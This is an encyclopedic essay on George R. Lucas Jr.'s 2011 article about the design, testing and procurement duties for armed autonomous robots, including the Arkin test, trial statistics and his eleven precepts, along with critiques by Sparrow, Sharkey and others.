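# George R. Lucas Jr.'s "Industrial Challenges of Military Robotics" (2011)

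## The article and the debate it entered

"Industrial Challenges of Military Robotics" (2011) is an article by the philosopher George R. Lucas Jr. about the obligations that designers, manufacturers and buyers of armed robots have under the law of war and to the people the machines may harm. It appeared in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, volume 10, issue 4, pages 274 to 295. Lucas proposes a way for defense companies and the armed forces that buy from them to design and test these robots and answer for their accidents.

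Lucas did research in particle physics as an undergraduate, according to a profile by Jacob Sandstrom, and began graduate work in physics at Northwestern University before changing to philosophy, in which he took his doctorate in 1978. By 2013 he was professor of philosophy and public policy at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, and held a chair in ethics at the US Naval Academy. He is now emeritus at both and a research associate of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, according to the institute's biography of him, *George Lucas*. The Postgraduate School classes his 23-page preprint as a work of the US government, which carries no copyright in the United States. Lucas wrote it as an employee of that government, which buys military robots from the industry he discusses.

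### The terms, at a checkpoint

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, whether someone steers it remotely or its own software does. Lethal autonomy is the ability of an armed machine to select and attack targets without a further human decision. Many unmanned systems lack it. For example, a crew on the ground flies the Predator drone and decides when to fire.

A gun mounted beside a road barrier, with cameras trained on approaching traffic, is only an unmanned system if a soldier in a bunker watches the screen and pulls the trigger. It also has lethal autonomy if its software classifies an oncoming car as an attack and opens fire.

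In both cases the law of armed conflict applies. These international rules on how states and fighters may wage war are also called international humanitarian law, and two of them matter most here. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes the wording, under which combatants may "not make civilians the object of attack" or carry out attacks that are "indiscriminate in nature". At the barrier, the rule forbids shooting a family that has missed the stop sign. Proportionality requires that expected civilian harm not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the car holds a bomber but a crowded bus stop stands beside the barrier, whoever controls the gun has to weigh the harm to bystanders against the threat before firing.

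Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given mission. They can be far more concrete than the law. At the checkpoint, they might require soldiers to warn by loudspeaker at a hundred meters, fire a warning shot at fifty, and aim at the engine before the driver. Orders like these are much easier to write as code than the legal standard "not excessive." This matters for Lucas because his proposal relies on rules of engagement that a machine can follow.

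Writers on the subject have never agreed on how much existing weaponry counts as autonomous. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer robots*, the 2007 paper that opened the debate, listed cruise missiles and torpedoes among the "autonomous weapon systems" already in service. Lucas said in a talk at Santa Clara University, summarized in the Markkula Center's *Can a machine have a conscience?*, that autonomous military robots with lethal capabilities did not yet exist. A weapon like the Harpy is an intermediate case. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes it as a munition that searches a limited area for enemy radars. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* still criticizes opponents for using too broad a definition.

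### The debate from 2007 to 2011

The US armed forces had 167 unmanned aircraft in 2001 and more than seven thousand in 2010, according to Canning and Dabringer (2010) in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*. The Pentagon had ordered its first ten Predators only in 1994. On the ground, the US Army was promising that its Future Combat Systems project would produce what Sparrow called a "robot army" by 2012.

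The Navy's Office of Naval Research sponsored *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a survey of the ethical problems by Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), two philosophers and a roboticist at California Polytechnic State University. Its acknowledgements thank Lucas, Sparrow, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, so people who would soon be arguing in print had already advised on the same report. A shorter paper by Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), *Robots in War*, listed the attractions of military robots: they could save soldiers' lives, defuse roadside bombs and work in caves or under water, and they would bring no emotions to the battlefield.

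Opinion was split on whether a machine should ever choose its own targets. Arkin thought that robots might one day obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do, and Sharkey flatly disagreed; the *Journal of Military Ethics* printed both papers in its 2010 volume. Sparrow held that deploying such weapons would be unethical because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they caused. He, Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro were also leading a campaign to outlaw them. In *Military Robotics and the Robotics Community's Responsibility*, Arkin (2011) told fellow roboticists that many people saw their technology as a possible revolution in warfare, on a level with the longbow or the aircraft carrier.

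Public attention, meanwhile, was mostly on remotely piloted aircraft and the American practice of targeted killing. In *Automated Warfare*, a 2014 law review article, Lucas complained that this focus had crowded out unarmed ground robots, which had explored booby-trapped caves at Tora Bora in Afghanistan, dismantled bombs and retrieved casualties. His complaint is fair, at least for his own topic, because whether the United States should kill a particular person with a drone is a question about a human decision, and answering it does little to settle whether software should ever make such a decision.

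### The thesis, and a different question

According to its abstract, the 2011 article evaluates the "drive toward greater autonomy" in armed unmanned systems. It begins with the main criticisms of lethal autonomy, both engineering and ethical, and then turns to how industry and the military could address them in design, testing and manufacture.

Lucas's answer has two parts. The first is a reliability test, in which the robot must meet quantitative benchmarks for complying with rules of engagement written in a form that a computer can execute. The second is a standard of "due care" taken from product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for injuries their goods cause. Due care means the precautions, including rigorous testing, that a manufacturer must take to avoid blame for later harm.

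Lucas models the procedure on what armies already do with people. Before a competent army posts a recruit at a checkpoint, it teaches the recruit the rules, checks that the lesson has stuck and puts an officer in charge. If a well-trained soldier still shoots an innocent driver by honest mistake, a decent government accepts responsibility and compensates the family. Lucas wants the same sequence for the robot. In his abstract, he attributes these habits to "well-intentioned governments and militaries", so the analogy gives no reason to expect that a government that dismisses its soldiers' mistakes will treat the victims of its machines any better.

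Sparrow and Sharkey had argued, and P. W. Singer had repeated in the bestselling book *Wired for War* (2009), that nobody can meaningfully hold an autonomous weapon accountable for a war crime. From this they concluded that developing, making or deploying one would violate international law. Lucas's procedure responds by describing what the people and institutions behind the weapon would have to do, without trying to show that a machine can be accountable.

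Much of the writing around Lucas concerned machine morality, the project of giving machines a working model of moral reasoning. The article cites one such work, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*. Lucas instead asks what the makers must specify, test and answer for. He put this most bluntly in a *Utah Law Review* essay, *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*: "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical" (Lucas, 2013). On this view, the military needs machines that work safely and reliably and stay within the law. Engineers ought to build to that standard if they can, "and otherwise to desist until they succeed". The last clause makes the position conditional, since it means that a robot that fails its tests must stay in the laboratory.

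In the Santa Clara talk, Lucas again replaced the question of whether a machine could have a conscience with the question of whether engineers could design a robot to comply with the laws of war and the demands of morality. He answered no to the first and "maybe" to the second.

Lucas observed in the 2013 essay that members of the public use "ethics" to mean personal intuition, good outcomes or mere obedience to law, while many engineers regard ethicists as technological illiterates out to stop progress. A specification is appealing partly for diplomatic reasons, because it gives both sides something they can check. But someone still has to make the ethical choices, such as how likely it must be that a driver is hostile before the checkpoint gun fires, and that decision is now written into a technical document. A test score also will not persuade critics who think it is wrong for any machine,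 however accurate, to decide to kill someone.

The idea of putting ethics into the design predates Lucas's article. Sparrow (2008) had already sorted the duties of designers of unmanned systems under two headings, "Building Safe Systems" and "Designing for the Law of Armed Conflict". Lucas cited that paper alongside his own article in 2013. The two men seem to have agreed early on that designers have such duties, but they disagreed about whether fulfilling them could ever make lethal autonomy acceptable.

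### What Lucas wrote next

The 2011 article set out the two-part procedure and what Lucas calls the Arkin test, which requires a robot to comply with the law at least as well as humans do in similar circumstances. His 2013 chapter "Engineering, Ethics, and Industry", in Bradley Strawser's anthology *Killing by Remote Control*, treated legality and morality as properties of the people and equipment together. The Blog of the APA quotes him as saying that they belong to "the system as a whole, not solely its machine components". His *Utah Law Review* essay of the same year turned this position into eleven precepts, which he offered as soft law, meaning agreed standards that guide conduct without the binding force of treaties or statutes. He took that approach from *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 paper he co-wrote with Marchant, Allenby and others. "Automated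 Warfare" (2014) reviewed the literature since 2007 and applied the precepts to border surveillance, drug interdiction and domestic policing. Lucas later published an article on naval robots (2016) and the book *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies* (2022), and co-edited a collection on military AI (2023).

Lucas appears to have kept his proposal but softened what he says about ethics. In 2013 he dismissed discussions of ethics and morality in unmanned systems as, for the present, "largely irrelevant". But in *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas 2016), he and Sparrow, his old opponent, state their conviction that "the law does not exhaust ethics" and allow that a lawful act may still be morally impermissible. They expect distinction to be easier for machines at sea than on land, though they describe four kinds of case in which it remains a profound challenge. They argue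 that proportionality looks "very difficult for machines" even at sea, once one counts damage to the environment and the deaths of enemy combatants as well as harm to civilians.

It is hard to know how much of this to attribute to Lucas, since he and Sparrow say they write from "somewhat contrasting ideological perspectives". But he evidently did not regard the joint paper as a mistake, because he gave a chapter of his 2022 book the same title. If he accepts the point about proportionality, it bears directly on the 2011 scheme. A benchmark for compliance is only as good as the rules that engineers can formalize, and he and Sparrow expect machines to handle proportionality badly.

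Lucas's later work also shifts its focus from the product to the people. *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies* (2022) discusses the professional norms that oblige engineers and officers to avoid reckless endangerment and criminal negligence, and how the professions might strengthen their voluntary codes. The introduction to *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023) focuses mainly on the soldiers and commanders who serve alongside AI-enabled machines, and calls clear lines of human responsibility "of paramount importance". The shift is smaller than it may look, since one of the 2013 precepts already forbade leaving the decision to attack solely to a machine without human oversight. Lucas also continues to address his first audience in the last chapter of the 2022 book, "Law and Ethics for Defense Industries and Engineers".

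## Compliance with the law as a design specification

### The Arkin test

Lucas's design specification for legal compliance uses human soldiers as the benchmark. His *Utah Law Review* essay, citing page 281 of the 2011 article, defines the Arkin test as the criterion that robots comply "as, or more, effectively" with the limits that the law of armed conflict puts on force and harm "than human combatants under similar circumstances". Elsewhere in the essay he requires that the robot be "demonstrably capable" of this, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to field it.

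The standard does not require perfection, and it depends on the task. The same robot could meet it for hunting submarines and fail it for guarding a checkpoint. Lucas does not specify which humans set the standard. A rested company of professionals and a frightened militia after a week of ambushes could both count as human combatants in similar circumstances, but a robot could much more easily outperform the militia in complying with the law.

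Lucas compares his criterion to the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if a judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person. A machine meets Lucas's criterion once its behavior is "indistinguishable from (let alone better than)" human behavior in a given context. The comparison is loose, since a robot that never shot a civilian would be easy to tell apart from real soldiers and would still pass. As in the Turing test, though, the examiner looks only at behavior and need not settle whether the machine understands the rules it follows.

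Lucas finds his own label, a test of robot "morality", somewhat misleading because the test measures compliance with law, not moral judgment. Yet his fifth precept holds that a robot that passes satisfies the requirements of "international law and morality" in armed conflict. He seems to assume that morality requires nothing more of a weapon than obeying the law.

Lucas's case against machine morality can be reconstructed as follows. People who ask for ethical robots mostly fear machines that kill the wrong people. The law and the rules of engagement already forbid that. If engineers can turn those prohibitions into requirements and test a robot against them, the robot can give people what they wanted without any moral reasoning. Lucas calls a working model of moral reasoning "hardly impossible", but he expects it to take a formidable effort, and on this argument the armed forces don't need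 one. It is doubtful that engineers can turn all the prohibitions into testable requirements, because applying some legal rules may take moral judgment.

### Arkin's software and Sharkey's reply

Ronald Arkin, after whom Lucas named the test, had a more ambitious program, which he called ethical autonomy. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that even imperfect robots could reduce civilian deaths and property damage if they outdid soldiers. An earlier technical report of his describes the software. FoAM's *robot ethics*, a web page of an arts and science network, reprints the abstract, which lists four parts:

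- a mechanism that suppresses unethical behavior after the robot's software has generated it;
- behaviors that incorporate ethical constraints from the start;
- "affective functions", modeled on emotion, that adapt the robot after an unethical act;
- a mechanism that advises operators of their responsibility for deploying the robot.

At a checkpoint, the first part would block a shot that the targeting software had proposed, and the second would keep the software from proposing it. Lucas could accept both, since an engineer can test a constraint, but he has no obvious need for artificial emotions. Arkin was modest about the results. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) quoted the report as calling its first steps "very preliminary". Arkin also explains that he does not use "autonomy" in the philosopher's sense of free will. So Lucas and Arkin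 disagree less about the engineering than their vocabulary suggests.

Arkin's argument for trying rests on how badly people behave in war. Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* (2022), a paper from the US Military Academy, recounts the evidence from an official Army survey, which found permissive attitudes toward the abuse and torture of civilians among soldiers returning from Iraq. Designers could make robots more cautious about harming bystanders. But Schieman adds that even soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires of them, which machines so far have generally been unable to do.

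Noel Sharkey thought Arkin was promising something computers could not do. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), Sharkey argued that robots cannot tell combatants from noncombatants or ensure that a response is proportionate. His direct reply to Arkin, *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), applied both worries to American plans to move in stages from human control of each attack to full autonomy. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he called for a prohibition on lethal targeting by free-ranging robots and blamed part of the enthusiasm for them on myths about artificial intelligence.

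Technology has advanced more on distinction than on proportionality, the two failings Sharkey identifies. According to a statement on the website of the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018), experts who met in 2014 saw no prospect of robots managing distinction in the foreseeable future. The statement predicts gradual improvement in sensing, but on proportionality it says only that software might help reduce collateral damage, not that it can make the judgment. Sensing has indeed improved, and Schieman counts computer image recognition among the breakthroughs of recent years, but better sensing does not enable a robot to judge how many bystanders' deaths the destruction of a bridge would justify.

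Schieman explains why rules of this second kind are hard to program. A computer command specifies an exact condition and action, but many laws of war depend on words such as "reasonable" and "proportionate", which people interpret using shared social norms. For example, the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. How much this rule forbids depends on how strictly "reasonable" is interpreted. Schieman regards the difficulty as an empirical problem that research may yet solve.

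Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) went further and concluded that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable of meeting" the law's standards. Lucas called that report well intentioned but often badly informed on technical matters. He thought a ban premature and unenforceable, and feared that it would hold back robots for disaster relief. Much of Sharkey's skepticism is compatible with Lucas's position, because a robot that cannot comply fails the test. A harder problem for him is that there may be no test of proportionality, because examiners have no agreed list of right answers against which to judge the robot.

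### The submarine and the sanctuary

Lucas's best example of a law that engineers can write down is a maritime one. In "Automated Warfare", he imagines an American reconnaissance mission near the islands that Japan calls Senkaku and China calls Diaoyu. A crewed vessel serves as the command center for several unmanned underwater vehicles, which search, report what they find, and then carry on or return. One of them detects an adversary's submarine surveying the seabed for minerals. The submarine flees into a marine sanctuary that a third country, perhaps the Philippines, administers and has closed to such traffic.

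The vehicle can either break the law by continuing to track the submarine or stop and lose it. Lucas points out that a human commander would face the same choice, and that standing orders already require the commander to contact headquarters for clearance or else stop. He thinks engineers could "relatively easily" program the vehicle to do the same, and he calls this kind of mission "highly scripted".

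If the vehicle's planned course crosses the sanctuary boundary, the script might have it stop short and ask for clearance. The vehicle would proceed if clearance arrived within a set time, and otherwise break off and go home. The rule works because the boundary is a set of coordinates that the vehicle can compare with its own position, allowing a margin for navigation error. The vehicle has few permitted actions, and the default, turning back, endangers nobody. Headquarters still makes the hard judgment of whether tracking this submarine justifies entering protected waters.

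Sparrow and Lucas note in their 2016 paper on naval robots that a submersible may reveal its position by transmitting. If the vehicle therefore cannot call for permission, the script still works because it treats silence as a refusal, and the programmers still know what to write. But adversaries will soon learn that sanctuaries are good places to hide, so the navy loses some intelligence by following the law.

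Suppose next that the submarine has an accident inside the sanctuary and its crew end up in the water. Seafarers have a duty to help people lost at sea, whatever their nationality, when they can do so safely. The rule against entering now conflicts with the duty to rescue. Engineers could rank the two in advance, and Sparrow and Lucas suggest that an unmanned vessel might at least release life rafts or a locator beacon. But each clause added to the script requires a sensor that can detect when it applies, so the vehicle would also have to detect that people were in distress, and perhaps whether they were faking it.

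The script fails more seriously once the vehicle carries torpedoes and has orders to sink enemy warships. The vehicle must then tell an enemy ship from a neutral one of the same class, which may require reasoning from where the ship has been and how it is behaving. Programmers could restore a concrete rule by letting the vehicle attack only ships that are already firing, but it would then lose much of its military use. Machines might be able to recognize surrender if warships carried a "surrender beacon". The beacon would not help a listing, burning ship whose crew can no longer signal, and Sparrow and Lucas hold that attacking such a ship may be wrong even where it is legal.

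Finally, the enemy warship might be beside a coral reef. The commander would then have to weigh the military value of sinking the ship against the environmental damage, with no fixed threshold for when that damage is excessive. Tides and currents would spread the damage in ways that are hard to predict, and people disagree about the value of what it would harm.

Asking headquarters helps less in these later cases. The sanctuary's boundary determines when the vehicle should ask, but with a doubtful target the vehicle has to detect the uncertainty itself. Sparrow and Lucas warn that estimating the risk of a wrongful attack may be no easier than identifying the target. Sparrow expects machines to remain unable to judge proportionality for the foreseeable future, but Lucas is "less pessimistic" and considers their potential to outdo limited human judgment an important part of their promise.

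The original example therefore supports a narrower claim than Lucas needs for lethal autonomy, because it involves a reconnaissance vehicle whose worst mistake would be trespass. Lucas might reply that engineering progresses by starting with easy cases. According to the Markkula Center, he observed in his Santa Clara talk that philosophers love borderline cases while engineers begin with what is easy, and he did not expect armies to use autonomous robots in ground fighting like that in Afghanistan. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Letendre (2020), dean of faculty at the US Air Force Academy, describes guided missiles and fire-and-forget weapons as "scripted" robots. In that sense, scripts have governed weapons for a long time. It remains unclear how many missions a script can cover before it starts to depend on words like "reasonable".

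### Benchmarks and the number of trials

In his tenth precept, Lucas explains how to measure compliance. Before testing, someone must determine quantitative benchmarks for human performance "under the conditions of anticipated use", and the machine must then meet or exceed them. Fixing the numbers in advance keeps a developer from choosing a flattering standard after seeing the results. Lucas also wants buyers to write the benchmarks into their contracts.

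The precept contains no figures, so the following illustration is not from Lucas. Suppose that soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly open fire in 1% of encounters. If a machine had the same error rate, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without error would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at 299 trials. An error-free run of 299 representative trials would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the machine errs less often than the soldiers. In general, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the human error rate. If soldiers err only once in 1,000 encounters, the machine needs about 2,995 error-free trials.

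The test also fails many good machines. One that errs half as often as the soldiers, in 0.5% of encounters, has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake. Testers could allow one error, but would then need 473 trials for the same confidence. A machine exactly as good as the soldiers, which the Arkin test would permit, will fail the 299-trial version about 95% of the time. No finite number of trials can prove exact equality, so testers can show only that a machine is not worse by more than some margin. Because the errors are deaths, someone has to decide how large a margin is acceptable.

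This calculation assumes that the human error rate is known. Arkin's survey measured soldiers' attitudes, which cannot be converted into mistakes per encounter. Records of wrongful shootings would not be enough either, because the calculation also requires the number of times soldiers correctly held their fire. An army could put its own soldiers through the trials. If they made three errors in 300 encounters, the estimate would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If it were 0.2%, the machine would need roughly 1,500 flawless trials instead of 299.

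The trials must also resemble the war in which the software will be used. Running the same simulated road 299 times is closer to one trial than to 299, and an enemy who learns what the software looks for will produce encounters that no tester included. A clean record in the field can be just as hard to interpret. Sparrow and Lucas mention CAPTOR, a moored mine that detects submarines by sound and launches a torpedo at them. The United States has had versions of it since 1979, and as of 2016 it had caused no noncombatant casualties. But nobody can calculate an error rate from that record without knowing how many vessels came within the mine's range while it was armed.

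A software update that improves recognition of trucks may worsen recognition of ambulances, so results for the old version are at best partial evidence about the new one. A developer who releases a version every month would need 299 new trials a month under the easier of the two benchmarks, unless engineers could show that the change did not affect targeting. Letendre would have military lawyers ask engineers how they tested a weapon's levels of autonomy, and whether those levels vary with the mission or the environment. These questions now apply to weapons in use, as *Warfare* (2026) describes automated weapons as already on the battlefield and increasingly able to replace soldiers.

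An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate for one group of people. A checkpoint gun might make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall but more mistakes involving children. Lucas's precept is compatible with separate benchmarks for such cases, and a careful buyer would want them, though each one needs its own trials.

### From permission to duty

Lucas does not stop at allowing robots that pass. Under some conditions he holds that commanders are morally required to use them. His argument draws on several of the 2013 precepts:

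1. A lawful and justified mission stays so when its technology changes, for instance when "demonstrably reliable software" replaces a pilot. Lucas excepts weapons that treaties already ban, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that are evil in themselves (precept 1).
2. States owe their own forces every possible reduction of risk on such missions (precept 2).
3. Forces must use the available means that promise the closest compliance with the law and the rules of engagement (precept 4).
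4. A robot that complies at least as reliably as humans may lawfully replace them (precept 5).
5. So when a robot promises both less risk to its own side and better compliance, using it is morally required (also precept 5).

Lucas credits the second premise to a 2010 paper by the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who argued for a duty to use unmanned aircraft. One objection is that robots make a fight unfair. Lucas rejects it because, under his third precept, states do not owe their enemies equal risk. He thinks the objection confuses war with medieval jousting.

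The premises fit together well, and the Arkin test is important among them because it rules out any robot that complies with the law less well than soldiers do, however many soldiers it saves. The argument is less tidy for robots that pass the test. If a robot complies exactly as well as soldiers and spares them danger, the second premise alone would seem to make its use a duty, yet Lucas also asks for better compliance. He sets a looser standard of evidence for the duty, which depends on what a robot's performance "promises", than for permission, which depends on what the robot "can be shown" to do.

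The third premise may also favor a different machine from the one its defenders have in mind, because it covers all available means, including a remotely piloted vehicle or a robot whose every shot an officer approves. If either complies with the law better than a fully autonomous weapon, the premise favors using it instead. Lucas separately forbids leaving the decision to attack solely to a machine, so even his duty to use a robot does not permit unsupervised killing.

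The first premise also has a drawback, because it takes the mission as given and asks who or what should carry it out. One of the counterarguments to military robots that Arkin lists is that they may lower the threshold for entering a war. If governments launch more missions because fewer of their soldiers will die, civilians could suffer more in total even though each mission complies better with the law. Lucas's precepts apply to missions one at a time, so they would not account for this increase.

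### Respect for the people killed

The argument is weakest in its exception for weapons that are evil in themselves. The ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed putting lethal autonomy in that category, alongside rape and biological weapons. Lucas accepted that this would make his first precept moot, but replied that the comparison was far from obvious and that Wallach relied on the "largely discredited" objection that nobody can hold a machine accountable.

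In 2016 Sparrow defended the same classification with a reason that Lucas's answer does not address. He conceded that robots might become reliable in restricted settings such as antisubmarine warfare, perhaps more reliable than people. But he argued, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that even in war an attacker must relate to the target as a human being, and that applying the rule of distinction is part of doing so. When software selects the target, perhaps nobody has related to the person who dies in that way.

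An obvious reply is that the robot is a tool and the officer who launches it does the killing. Officers already fire cruise missiles at coordinates without knowing who is there. Sparrow gave this reply considerable weight and fell back on a second argument, about what choosing such a tool expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for their humanity. Social convention partly determines what counts as contempt, and Sparrow took public hostility to killer robots as evidence that sending one shows contempt for the enemy. He admitted that relying on convention made his case weaker than many critics would like, but he thought it was strong enough to justify a treaty.

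Conventions can change, and this one might if people grow used to autonomous machines elsewhere in life. A family approaching the checkpoint might also care much more about surviving than about whether a human chose to shoot. If robots did kill far fewer civilians, it would be hard to justify the additional deaths caused by refusing to use them out of respect. Still, Sparrow's objection can weaken Lucas's argument without being decisive, because Lucas moves directly from better compliance and lower risk to a moral requirement to use robots, which leaves no room for other moral considerations to count against them.

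In their joint paper, Sparrow and Lucas leave the matter open but say it depends on how the rules of war are understood. If the rules exist mainly to protect noncombatants, a robot that does this as well as humans complies with them, and using one that does better may be mandatory. If the rules are instead demands on the person who decides to kill, a weapon that attacks without a person willing it at that moment cannot comply, however good its results.

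## What engineers, manufacturers and buyers must do

### Who does what

In the 2011 article, Lucas asked for rules of engagement that a computer can execute, benchmarks for complying with them, and due care from the manufacturer. His 2013 precepts specify in more detail who must do these things and add duties for the officials who buy the robots.

Engineers must turn legal rules and military orders into instructions for a machine. If the order is to fire a warning shot at fifty meters, someone has to decide how the checkpoint gun measures that distance in rain, how long it then waits for the driver to brake, and whether a car sliding on gravel counts as braking. Engineers can't leave these questions to common sense, as an officer would with a soldier. They will often find that no lawyer or officer has settled them, so much of their work is going back to ask.

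Some omissions from a specification are hard to foresee. Marchant and colleagues, including Lucas and Arkin, recount that during the 1991 Gulf War several Iraqis on Faylaka Island raised makeshift white flags to an unarmed drone. The drone was checking the damage from a battleship's shelling, so its designers had little reason to think about surrender. If a later model carries missiles and can use lethal force autonomously, its specification has to cover surrender by white flag.

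The manufacturer's main duty is to test. Precept 7, on due care, covers research, development, design and manufacture, and requires firms to comply rigorously with the first five precepts. Good faith requires at least rigorous testing for safe and reliable operation. If a firm does all this with full knowledge of the precepts, Lucas would treat its work as legally permissible and morally justifiable. He deals separately with compensation for accidents that happen anyway and with penalties for firms that skip or falsify the tests.

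Precept 7 lists only precepts 1 to 5 among those that manufacturers must rigorously follow, which leaves out precept 6, the rule on human oversight. The omission may be a slip, since precept 8 refers to due care as "Precept 6", which suggests that Lucas inserted the oversight rule late and did not correct every number. It still matters because an officer can oversee the checkpoint gun only if its designers have made that possible, for instance by having it display its intended target and wait a few seconds before firing. A careful buyer would put such features in the contract.

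Under precept 11, acquisition officials must include the benchmarks of human performance alongside the other technical specifications in their requests for proposals (the documents that invite companies to bid) or in the contracts. This may be the most practical idea in the essay. A company bidding for the checkpoint gun would know from the start how often the gun may shoot wrongly, and could include the cost of the trials in its price. If officials set the figure after the company has built the gun, everyone involved has a reason to accept whatever error rate the gun achieves.

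Precept 11 also requires everyone engaged in the research, design, manufacture, acquisition or use of military unmanned systems to attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the precepts, then sign a copy and file it with the authorities before continuing to work. Government agencies must sponsor the seminar and help contractors file their forms. Eight hours is enough to explain eleven precepts, but far too little to teach a programmer how a military lawyer thinks about proportionality. The signature probably matters more than the seminar, because Precept 7 protects only people who worked with full knowledge of the precepts, and a signed form is evidence of that knowledge. The form also makes it hard for an engineer to plead ignorance after an accident.

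The scheme suits a company that builds a whole weapon for one customer, but it works less well for a firm that sells image-recognition software to thousands of customers, one of whom connects it to a gun. The firm's programmers may not think they work on unmanned systems "for military purposes", so they might never attend the seminar, even though errors in their software could get people killed at the checkpoint.

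### Safe machines and lawful machines

In 2009, Sparrow divided designers' duties into building safe systems and designing for the law of armed conflict. A gun at the checkpoint that fires when someone slams a truck door has a safety defect. If it shoots a family because its designers made it treat every fast car as an attack, it has a legal defect, even though it works exactly as they intended. Engineers can find the faulty trigger by shaking, soaking and overloading the gun, but those tests won't reveal the bad rule because the gun is following it correctly.

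Lucas mostly treats safety and legality as one issue. Under precept 10, testers measure safety and reliability against benchmarks of human performance. This makes sense for choosing targets, since soldiers also get targets wrong, but much less sense for faults that have no human counterpart, such as software freezing or an intruder taking over the controls. Engineers need an absolute limit for those faults, and Sparrow's separate heading for safety makes this easier to see.

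Lucas also places obligations on the buyer. A designer who wants another year of trials usually needs the official who holds the budget to pay for it.

### Who decides that the robot has passed

Lucas's central demand is that makers meet the standard or desist until they succeed. This can hardly rule out further development, since without it they would never succeed, but they have to wait to deploy until they meet the standard.

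Lucas does not say who judges whether a robot has met the standard. Precept 5 allows an army to use a robot that "can be shown" to comply with the law, but it does not specify to whom the developer must show this. Precept 7 makes testing part of the manufacturer's own good faith. Unless the buyer steps in, the judgment is left to the manufacturer, which profits if the robot passes.

Honest testing would not fully solve this problem. In the 299-trial checkpoint test, a gun that is only as good as the soldiers still has about a 5% chance of passing. If the company may run the series ten times and submit the best result, the chance that at least one series passes rises to about 40%, even though the company has falsified nothing. To prevent this, the buyer could require the company to register each series before it starts and report the results of every series.

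Buyers have their own reasons to approve unmanned machines. According to Marchant and colleagues, the US Congress ordered in 2001 that a third of deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground vehicles by 2015. Officials could meet such a quota with machines that comply poorly with the law. Companies advertised what they thought their customers wanted. The president of QinetiQ said its new armed ground robot would "enhance the warfighter's capability and lethality".

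An army has a strong interest in rejecting a gun that kills its own soldiers, but a weaker interest in rejecting one that kills foreign civilians, because they have no say in its purchases. Self-interest therefore guards better against the safety defects Sparrow describes than against the legal ones. Lucas's scheme needs an examiner who does not answer to the company or to the office that ordered the weapon.

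The US Department of Defense has a procedure for reviewing autonomous weapons, but the decision stays inside the department. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of these weapons and new tests after software changes. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many weapons with lethal autonomy before development begins and again before forces receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The directive does not include the central requirement of Lucas's proposal, that a weapon match a benchmark of human performance.

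Whether a weapon gets the senior review also depends on how officials classify it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, warned that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, just as the Pentagon is pushing to put AI into its weapons. An office that can describe its weapon as semi-autonomous may be able to avoid the review.

### Refusing the work

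Lucas would have engineers desist only until they succeed, but some critics want them to stay away from military robots altogether. Sparrow has asked whether computer scientists and engineers should work on such robots, a question he admits many of his readers might not welcome. One of his reasons is that many human needs are more urgent. This objection applies even to a robot that passes every test, because an engineer who could build a lawful checkpoint gun might still do more good by working on water pumps.

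Arkin assumes that people will probably go on fighting wars, as they always have. If so, an engineer who refuses the work may mostly just leave it to someone else, who may care less about civilians. This argument is fairly strong for a lone programmer. It is weaker for a whole profession, or for one of the few companies able to build a particular system, because their refusal could delay the weapon or make it worse. The argument would also excuse taking almost any job, so anyone who relies on it needs a limit, which Lucas's demand supplies.

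Engineers must sign Lucas's precepts to continue working, but the precepts include no safeguard for an employee who reports that the trials went badly or refuses to approve a release.

The AI company Anthropic prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in March the Defense Department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal from department systems within 180 days.

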